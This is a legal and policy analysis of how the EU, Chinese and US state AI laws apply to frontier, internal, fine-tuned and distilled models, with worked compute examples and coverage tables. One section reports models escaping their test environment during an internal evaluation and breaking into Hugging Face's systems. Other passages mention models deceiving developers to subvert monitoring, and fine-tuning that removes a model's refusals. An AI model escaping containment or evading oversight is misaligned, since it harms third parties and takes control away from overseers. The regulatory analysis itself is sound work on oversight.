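The authorities can also demand an assessment. The report goes to the provincial cyberspace office, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026), an explainer in the Southern Metropolis Daily. Mondaq's guide treats this assessment as separate from the one for filing because it concerns dangers such as self-harm and emotional dependence.

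The user numbers don't exempt small companies. A new companion app needs an assessment at launch, even with ten users. The numbers matter for services that were already running when the rules took effect and for those that grow after their first assessment. Mondaq's guide suggests that companies with existing services consider their user numbers, their risks and whether an official has contacted them.

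According to the same guide, the operators of several leading AI apps responded by announcing that they would close their customizable characters and agents on 15 July, or move them to separate apps. A company can leave the scope of a service rule by removing a feature, but it can't do the same with a compute trigger because it can't reduce the compute it has already used to train a model.

General chatbots are the hardest case. The legal commentary *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026) points out that people also become emotionally dependent on general products such as ChatGPT, and doubts that distinguishing between types of service can deal with this. It reads the rules as applying if the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship. A chatbot made for homework and emails would then fall outside them, even if some users became emotionally dependent on it.

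Mondaq's guide gives a broader interpretation, under which a product sold as a work assistant could be covered if it remembers an employee's moods across conversations, keeps up a relationship and expresses feelings. This seems closer to the text, since the exclusion for work assistants applies only if they don't provide continuing emotional interaction. It would also cover a growing number of general chatbots as their makers give them longer memories and warmer personalities.

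The Cyberspace Administration has asked for comments on a draft about digital virtual humans, according to 汉坤 (2026), a commentary by the Han Kun firm. If adopted, the draft would add another rule based on the kind of service.

### Ethics review

The Chinese rules that come closest to covering unreleased models are trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued in spring 2026. Latham & Watkins dates them to 20 March, Han Kun dates them to 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which translates them in full, dates them to 3 April. The agencies may have signed them on the earliest date.

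Article 2 of these measures covers AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It applies even if the developer offers no service to the public, so a lab that builds a model only for its own use may need a review, although the Interim Measures don't apply to it.

To start the review, the project's leader applies to the organization's ethics committee with a plan that includes testing methods, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. If the organization has no committee, an outside service center does the review. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

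Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the government organizes:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilize society or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The second category has nearly the same wording as Article 17 but covers development, so a general-purpose language model would plausibly qualify before anyone outside the lab had used it. However, Article 26 may make the expert review unnecessary if a procedure such as filing already covers the ethical requirements. A lab that plans a public chatbot might therefore skip the expert review, while one that keeps an equally capable model private might still need it.

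The ethics review covers six subjects, including whether a system is controllable. The committee considers how the system handles extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. This subject is closer to loss of control than any of the standard's 31 risk types. But the measures don't specify a test or a pass mark, and the developer's own committee usually makes the first judgement.

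The list also has gaps. The third category would cover an AI system that runs part of a power grid, but probably not a general coding agent that can break into other companies' computers, because its developer didn't build it for a dangerous setting. A model for designing proteins could need an ordinary review because of its possible effects on life and health, but nothing on the list clearly refers to it.

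### Hard cases

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, posts the weights for anyone to download, and runs no chatbot or API. Downloading a file is not the same as using a service that generates content, so the lab probably isn't a provider under the Interim Measures, though the words "other means" in Article 22 leave some room to argue that it is. Sun and Zeng raised this question about the draft, and the final text doesn't settle it.

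The lab might have a smaller duty under the deep-synthesis rules. According to the Han Kun overview, these require public-opinion services, and companies that give them technical support, to file their algorithms. If the lab counts as a technical supporter of the firms that run its model, it would have to file its algorithm, which is much less demanding than testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

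The duty to assess would instead fall on any company that offers the model to the mainland public as a chatbot. That company would struggle with the standard's section on training data, because it has the weights but not the data. If nobody hosts the model in China, nobody has a duty under Article 17, even if thousands of people have downloaded it.

A lab might sell API access to its model to 300 companies under individual contracts and have no consumer product. If a bank uses the API to summarize its own documents, neither the bank nor the lab is serving the public in any ordinary sense. If a retailer uses it for a chatbot on its website, the retailer is clearly offering a public service, and the lab may be a provider too, since it supplies that service through an API.

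Commercial pressure may matter more here than the definition. The retailer can use the easier registration route only if the lab has already filed its model, so it has a reason to choose a lab that has. An API that anyone can sign up for is a clearer case, because the lab itself offers the service to the public.

**A small public chatbot.** Two people train a language model with a billion parameters and put it online as a chatbot for students. It has 3,000 users and almost no revenue. They would have no duties under any US state law or the EU's systemic-risk rules. Under the Interim Measures they are providers, and on the broad reading of the public-opinion category they probably need an assessment and full filing.

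A provider that runs a public chatbot on its own model and follows the national standard has to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, along with 1,000 answers to risky questions and 600 answers in the refusal tests. At a minute each, these 5,600 checks would take one person about 93 hours. The provider would also need to write 3,000 test questions and collect 10,000 keywords. It could avoid much of this work by using a model that has already been filed and registering the chatbot with the local cyberspace office.

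## Release, deployment and internal use: the act that brings a model into scope

A company can train a model past every compute threshold and still have few or no duties until it releases, deploys or uses it. In California, New York and Illinois, some duties apply once training starts, and others apply only once people outside the company can use the model. The EU's rules apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

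These differences matter most for models that companies have not released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cites a common view among researchers that the models companies use internally are often the most capable at any given time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

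### What each law waits for

In the three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, so basic duties such as incident reporting apply even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

The transparency report comes later, when the developer "deploys" the model. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, explains deployment as making the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. Access that serves primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A lab can therefore let an outside firm test an unreleased model without publishing a report, but it must publish one before the same firm starts using the model for its ordinary work.

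It is harder to say whether a limited release brings a model into scope. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected and vetted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. California would presumably treat this as deployment, because a partner that uses the model to find flaws in its own software is a third party. Anthropic could argue that such a programme is partly an evaluation, but that argument weakens the longer the partners rely on the model.

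New York's act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. If a company trains a model in Texas and its engineers in Manhattan use it every day, the model is operating in New York, even though nobody outside the company has access. If all the engineers and servers are in Texas and the model has no outside users, the act probably does not cover it.

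In the EU, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* summarizes the many examples in the Commission's guidelines, including access through an API, a website or an app store, a copy on a customer's own computers, and an upload to a public repository. The definition doesn't require the provider to offer the model to everyone, so a release to a few vetted partners in the EU would probably be enough.

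The list also includes use in a company's own internal processes, if these are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide who gets a loan has therefore placed it on the market, even though no customer sees the model.

### Whether the AI Act covers a lab's internal models

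Few people would dispute the bank example, but it is much less clear whether the Act applies when an AI company uses an unreleased model for its own research and programming. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover such models and that companies can't assume it doesn't. Much of the dispute is about Recital 97, which brings internal models into scope but makes an exception for some of them.

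Under the integration rule, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo's main argument applies this rule to internal use. A model can do little for a company's staff until someone connects it to tools, files and an interface, which makes it part of an AI system. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". So a lab that gives its staff in the EU an internal coding agent puts the agent into service, and the model inside counts as placed on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for most models that companies use internally for real work.

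The argument needs some connection to the EU. Staff who use the agent in a Dublin office would probably provide one. If all the agent's users are in California, the lab could still fall under a separate provision for AI systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when Dublin staff work with the agent's research results. It is unclear how far the courts would take this.

Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market. The EU's deforestation regulation, for instance, treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But he concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

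The argument against coverage starts from Article 2, which applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. A provider could argue that legislators left out internal use of models on purpose, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The integration rule also appears only in a recital, which under EU case law can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

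An exception in the same recital, which Pistillo's memorandum quotes only in a footnote, is a harder problem for his argument. Under it, the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception prevails over the integration rule. If so, integration alone doesn't bring an internal model into scope, and coverage depends on what the model is used for.

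The dispute is largely about the meaning of "essential". An internal model that summarizes meetings is clearly not essential to a lab's products, but one that writes most of the code for the next commercial model may well be. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A lab in that position could reply that its engineers could still write the code, only more slowly. That argument would be hard to sustain if the lab couldn't release its products on schedule without the model. Bird & Bird notes that the guidelines quote the integration rule without explaining its limits.

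Two exemptions also cover research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when a company starts using the system internally. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at making or improving a product. By that standard, a model deliberately trained with a flaw so that researchers can study it would be exempt, while a model that makes training runs cheaper would not. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider,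 are enormous, and a general discovery may later improve a company's products.

The argument for covering an internal model that does much of a lab's product development seems stronger than the argument against, but it depends on a recital that no court has interpreted in this context.

Once the Act covers a model, its provider must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, including during development, before release. The European Commission describes the duty to notify as applying to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A lab that intends never to release a model could therefore conclude that it has nothing to notify, and the Commission might not learn that the model exists.

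### What California and New York require for internal use

The two state laws expressly mention internal use. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". According to the National Law Review, New York's guidance makes the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April.

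Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Giving a model to twelve researchers for a month could count, as could running thousands of copies of it for a weekend. The word affects only when the developer must review its assessments. The developer must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, however extensive the use, so what the state receives depends on which assessments the developer carries out under its own framework.

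The states also receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries. They give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be considerably more capable, although no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. The next summary may mention the increase, but the regulator learns only what the company chooses to include.

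New York's register will list developers but not their internal models, so the state will at least know which companies to ask. California has no register.

Still, both states go further than the EU for a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper note that signatories of the Code of Practice send the Commission a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. Even if the AI Act covers an internal model, the Commission would therefore mainly get the company's general safety framework.

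### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Only some of the five laws could have covered this model before the attack, and only if certain facts were true.

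| Law | In force in July 2026? | What would have brought the research model into scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | More than 10^25 FLOP or other evidence of high-impact capabilities, and either a shared pre-training run with a released model or internal use that counts as placing on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes | More than 10^26 operations |
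| New York RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | From then on, more than 10^26 operations and a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, its first duties begin in January 2027 | From then on, more than 10^26 operations |
| China, Interim Measures | Yes | A service for the mainland public, which an internal model is not |

California had the clearest rule. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so if the research model had passed 10^26 operations, the company's framework had to cover internal use of the model. On the default schedule, OpenAI would also have had to send the state two summaries by the end of June. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether either mentioned the model. The statute doesn't define "internal use", and OpenAI could argue that a cybersecurity evaluation is a test of the model, not a use of it.

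It is less certain that California required OpenAI to report the attack. Nelson Mullins lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception. A test of hacking skills probably isn't such an evaluation, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that OpenAI failed to notice what they did.

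Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a comment for the think tank cep, argues that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing of unreleased models and the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether it had to.

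Küsters's argument is strongest for a new model that no one has used except in tests. It is weaker if OpenAI's staff had already been using the research model for their work, because on Pistillo's reading the system was then in service and the testing exemption had ended.

The model's origin may matter even more. If OpenAI made the research model by giving a released model more reinforcement learning, the Commission would treat the two as the same model. The research model would then already have been on the market, and the testing exemption wouldn't help. If the research model came from a new pre-training run, its status would depend on the dispute about internal use. The incident could also have been reportable if any of the other models involved was on the market. The Commission's November question to OpenAI about which models had caused the incidents therefore matters legally.

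Even if the Act applied, the Commission could not enforce it until August, after the attack. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers include evaluating models before release. However, the Commission would have to know about an internal model before evaluating it.

Küsters compares pre-market testing of AI models with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during these tests, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. That would settle how to report such incidents without deciding whether every internal model belongs in the upper tier.

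### Older models and new versions

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Digital Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so it did not change the August 2027 deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

According to Bird & Bird, the extra time covers the model's whole life, including later updates by the same provider. For example, a lab might have released version 4 of its model in May 2025 and version 4.5 in February 2026. If version 4.5 is the old model with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the lab has until August 2027 to comply. If it comes from a new pre-training run, the duties apply from the day of release. Neither the version number nor the size of the improvement affects the deadline.

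This rule is easy to apply because a lab knows when it started a large pre-training run. But it favours labs that get most of their progress from reinforcement learning. A lab could delay its duties for two years by continuing to improve a base model from early 2025, while a competitor with a weaker but newer base would have to comply immediately. The advantage ends in August 2027, and few leading labs will probably still rely on such an old base by then.

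Internal use can make it unclear when a model was placed on the market. Suppose a lab began using a model in June 2025 for work essential to its products and released it to customers that October. If the internal use counted as placing on the market, the model was on the market before the deadline and the lab has until August 2027 to comply. If it didn't, the lab has had duties since October 2025. The lab would therefore benefit from a broad reading of the Act for this model, though it might oppose that reading for its other internal models.

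For the first year, until August 2026, the European Commission also would not treat signatories of the Code of Practice as having broken it if they had not yet implemented every commitment. For models with duties, an update can require new work even though the model is legally the same. Under the Code, a provider must revise its report to the Commission when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains access to more tools. The provider judges what is material, so a series of small updates may never lead to a revision.

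The state laws have no transition period for older models and don't take pre-training runs into account. A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model released in November 2025 would therefore need no report in California until its developer deploys a substantially modified version. Large frontier developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and a developer that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports.

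## Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. If the weights are public, a small firm can download a strong model for free and adapt it for a few thousand dollars. Regulators must then decide whether that firm is itself a developer, and whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the firm's total.

### Four techniques and what they cost

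Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, usually more specialized dataset. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own best models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

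The table applies each technique to a hypothetical dense model with 30 billion parameters. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's formula.

| Technique | Example | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on another 50 billion tokens | 9 × 10^21 | 0.25% |
| Distillation | A student with 3 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the original model wrote 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 7% |
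| Quantization | Rounding the weights, after running a million tokens through the model to limit the loss of quality | 6 × 10^16 | Practically none |
| Merging | Averaging two fine-tuned copies | 6 × 10^10 | Practically none |

These are small amounts, but fine-tuning has no upper limit. A company can spend more on further training than the original developer spent on the model.

### The EU's one-third rule

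Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a legal-software firm downloads the 30-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 50 billion tokens of contracts, the training takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP and costs about $10,000 at $2 an hour for an H100. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the firm is far below it. To become a provider, the firm would have to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $1.3 million.

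The Commission's April 2025 draft was much stricter. The firm would have exceeded its fixed threshold, which was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have covered modest changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones.

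If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. The lower figure would apply to the legal-software firm, which would exceed it by training on 185 billion tokens, at a cost of about $37,000. The firm would therefore become a provider after a thirty-sixth of the training it would need if the developer had disclosed the original compute. Modifiers of open models should rarely need the substitute figure, because anyone can count the parameters and make a reasonable guess at the number of training tokens.

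A firm that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model must document its own changes and have a copyright policy and a summary for the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless an open-source exemption applies. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

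The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. It can be unclear who the modifier is when a company lets customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, so the company that runs the API may be the modifier even though the customer supplied the data.

### Modifications that fall between two providers

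A model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to produce any existing weights its developer built on. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^24, the added compute equals 44% of the original, which makes the company a provider. The total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, so the systemic-risk presumption also applies.

If the company adds only 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, still above the threshold. But the modification used 22% of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the original developer's model is still below 10^25. Nobody would have the systemic-risk duties for the stronger version. The Commission could answer that the test is only indicative and that passing 10^25 is a significant change in itself. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations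 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats significance as a matter for case-by-case assessment, which would leave room for that answer.

Merging produces the same gap. Suppose two companies each add 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning to the same 9 × 10^24 model, and a hobbyist averages the two versions. The compute behind both sets of weights counts, so the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^25 if the shared pre-training counts once, or 2 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once seems right, since the original developer ran it once, but the guidelines don't settle this. Either way, the hobbyist has used very little compute and would not normally be a provider.

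The one-third threshold allows extensive modification when the original model is very large. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, so a company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. A company that used the same compute to train a new general-purpose model from scratch would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications add up, so a company might make four changes, each using 10% of the original's training compute, and argue that none of them reaches a third.

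The biggest weakness of the compute test is that some dangerous changes need very little compute. A small fine-tuning run can remove a model's trained refusals to help with weapons, which plausibly changes its systemic risk but would almost never use enough compute to meet the test. The Commission seems to expect the original provider to deal with this. It justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. For an open-weight model above the threshold, the provider's risk assessment should therefore cover what happens when other people remove the safeguards.

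The Commission expects few modifications to pass the test for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Distilled models in the EU

The provider of a distilled model need not count the compute used to train the teacher model, because the guidelines exclude compute used to train "parent" models. Under the usual rule for synthetic data, the provider must still count the compute used to generate any non-public training data the teacher produced.

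For example, a lab trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher writes 4 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The lab then trains a student with 20 billion active parameters on those tokens and 16 trillion ordinary ones, which takes another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although the teacher's training compute was five times the threshold. If the lab published the 4 trillion tokens, the student's total would fall to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

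The exclusion makes some sense, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher and a provider that buys data from another company can't easily find out how much compute the teacher used. But it also means the presumption won't cover the models whose abilities most exceed what their compute suggests. The Commission would have to rely on the capability test or designation to put such a student in the upper tier.

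Some developers make a small model by cutting away part of a large one and training the rest on the large model's outputs. The large model's training compute wouldn't count toward the small model's total if the small model is treated as distilled, but it would if the small model is treated as built on existing weights. The second treatment seems to fit better, since the large model's training produced the weights that the small model starts with. Two equally capable distilled models could then have different legal status because one started from random weights and the other from part of the large model.

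Distillation also makes it harder to tell whether a student model is new or a continuation of its teacher. A student trained from scratch has its own large pre-training run and is presumably a new model. If the lab instead starts from the teacher's weights, the student looks more like a later stage of the teacher's lifecycle, and the lab's duties for the teacher would cover it.

### Whose compute the states count

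California, New York and Illinois have no one-third rule. They add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run and apply the 10^26-operation threshold to the total. The calculation is simple when one company does all the training. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

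The harder case is a startup that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^22 of its own. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the count as covering later modifications "applied to the model", but doesn't specify who must have done the work. The statute refers to modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model". That wording doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own, so the startup's version is probably a frontier model.

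The startup may still not be a frontier developer. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold, and the startup itself has used 10^22 operations. A state lawyer could argue that the startup used the original developer's compute by building on its weights, but that strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also make every student who fine-tunes a large open model on a rented chip a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. New York and Illinois use matching definitions, so the answer is probably the same there. No court has ruled on the question.

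On the narrower reading, some frontier models have no frontier developer. If one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. Neither would have to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. In the committee-stage version that the Assembly analysed, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model was itself covered from 2027 if the fine-tuning exceeded a separate compute threshold. SB 53 has no such clause, which is a further reason to think it was not meant to cover people who fine-tune other companies' models.

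### New York's lost clause on distilled models

Of the three state laws, only New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, expressly covered distillation. According to National Law Review, that version also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to an ordinary frontier model and the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

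At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. The clause would therefore have covered student models that fall far below a pure compute threshold, regardless of who had trained the teacher model.

A reader's comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong discussion of the bill, quotes the distillation clause as applying to distillation from a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", the paragraph on ordinary frontier models. A model distilled from a distilled model was therefore not covered. The developer also had to meet the act's condition of $100 million in total compute spending, so a startup that spent only $6 million, distilling a rival's model, would have had no duties. The AI Alliance, an industry group that campaigned against the bill, left out this condition when it told readers that the clause imposed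 duties on anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. In practice the clause would mostly have reached the smaller models of companies that were already large.

The March 2026 amendment removed the clause on distilled models before it had applied to anyone. Governor Hochul's general reason for the changes was that the bill would put broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. Neither she nor the legislature seems to have published a reason for dropping distilled models in particular. The most likely explanation is that they wanted New York's text to match California's, which had no such clause.

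### Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, which the code-editor company Cursor released in May 2026, is a well-documented case of a strong model built on another company's weights. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method, which Cursor had already used for the previous version. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

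Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, against 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing, it scored 79.8%, between the other two models. These are the companies' own figures. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents.

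Cursor also disclosed that 85% of the model's compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. Its share was therefore between five and six times the original's, far more than a third. For a rough total, Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the pre-training of its predecessor K2, and Kimi's announcement adds about 15 trillion more for K2.5:

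6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If that is 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 used about 3.9 × 10^25, of which Cursor used 3.3 × 10^25. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, and it is unclear what Cursor included in its 85%. Only a large error would change the legal results. The total would fall below 10^25 if the original were about a quarter of the estimated size, and would pass 10^26 if the original were more than two and a half times that size.

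| Rule | Result for Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cursor is probably the provider of a systemic-risk model |
| California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 | Not a frontier model, even with Moonshot's compute included |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Not covered: the model is below 10^26, and so is the one it came from |
| China's Interim Measures | Covered only if Cursor offers it to the mainland public; an application that directly uses a filed model can register locally |

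Cursor could contest the EU result on several grounds. One is that the one-third test, which applies when the original isn't a systemic-risk model, counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks. But even if only a tenth of Cursor's share of the compute updated the parameters, that would be 57% of the original's compute, still above one-third.

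Cursor could also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but this looks weak because the Commission counts code as text and Composer can also write plans, search the web and answer questions. The models the Commission excludes do much narrower things, such as transcribing speech. Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk would be more promising, because Composer may be well behind the leading models outside programming, though Cursor's advertising of "frontier-level intelligence" would weaken that case.

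Cursor also could not easily pass the responsibility to Moonshot. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through a hosting company under an authorized commercial partnership. That describes a customer developing its own product, not a contractor training a model on Moonshot's behalf. Outsiders can't tell whether Cursor has notified the Commission.

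Cursor's next model will probably fall under the state laws too. The company is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the run will use about 4 × 10^26 operations. Because the model is trained from scratch, there will be no question of whether to count an earlier developer's compute.

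## Which current models each law covers and misses

Each of the five laws either covers a given model or does not, but determining which often requires figures that only the developer has. The table below applies the laws to twelve models on the market in early December 2026. Such lists go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements, shows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 17 November, and that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week as OpenAI.

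An answer is "certain" if published facts settle it, "likely" if they point clearly one way, and "undeterminable" if they don't. The token figures are the amounts of pre-training that would bring a model to 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's formula. Revenue is for 2025, which determines California's tiers in 2026. When the New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027, revenue for 2026 will count instead.

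| Model (developer) | Training compute | Group revenue above $500 million | How offered | EU systemic-risk tier | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | Filed in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Undeterminable | Yes (certain) | Closed; API and paid ChatGPT tools | Yes (certain) | Yes (likely) | No (likely) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Undeterminable | Yes (certain) | Closed; API and apps | Yes (certain) | Yes (likely) | No (likely) |
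| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Undeterminable | Yes (certain) | Closed; API and app | Yes (certain) | Yes (likely) | No (likely) |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Above 10^26 (likely) | Yes, with SpaceX (likely) | Closed | Yes (likely) | Yes (likely) | No (likely) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Undeterminable | Yes (certain) | Closed | Yes (likely) | Undeterminable | No (likely) |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Close to 10^25 (likely); 32 trillion tokens | Undeterminable | Open weights and API | Yes (likely) | No (likely) | No (likely) |
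| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) | Far below 10^25 (likely); 256 trillion tokens | Undeterminable | Open weights | No (likely) | No (certain) | No (likely) |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Above 10^25 (likely); 23 trillion tokens | Yes (certain) | Closed; API | Yes (likely) | No (likely) | Yes (likely) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Above 10^25 (likely); 16 trillion tokens | Undeterminable | Open weights | Yes (likely) | No (likely) | Yes (likely) |
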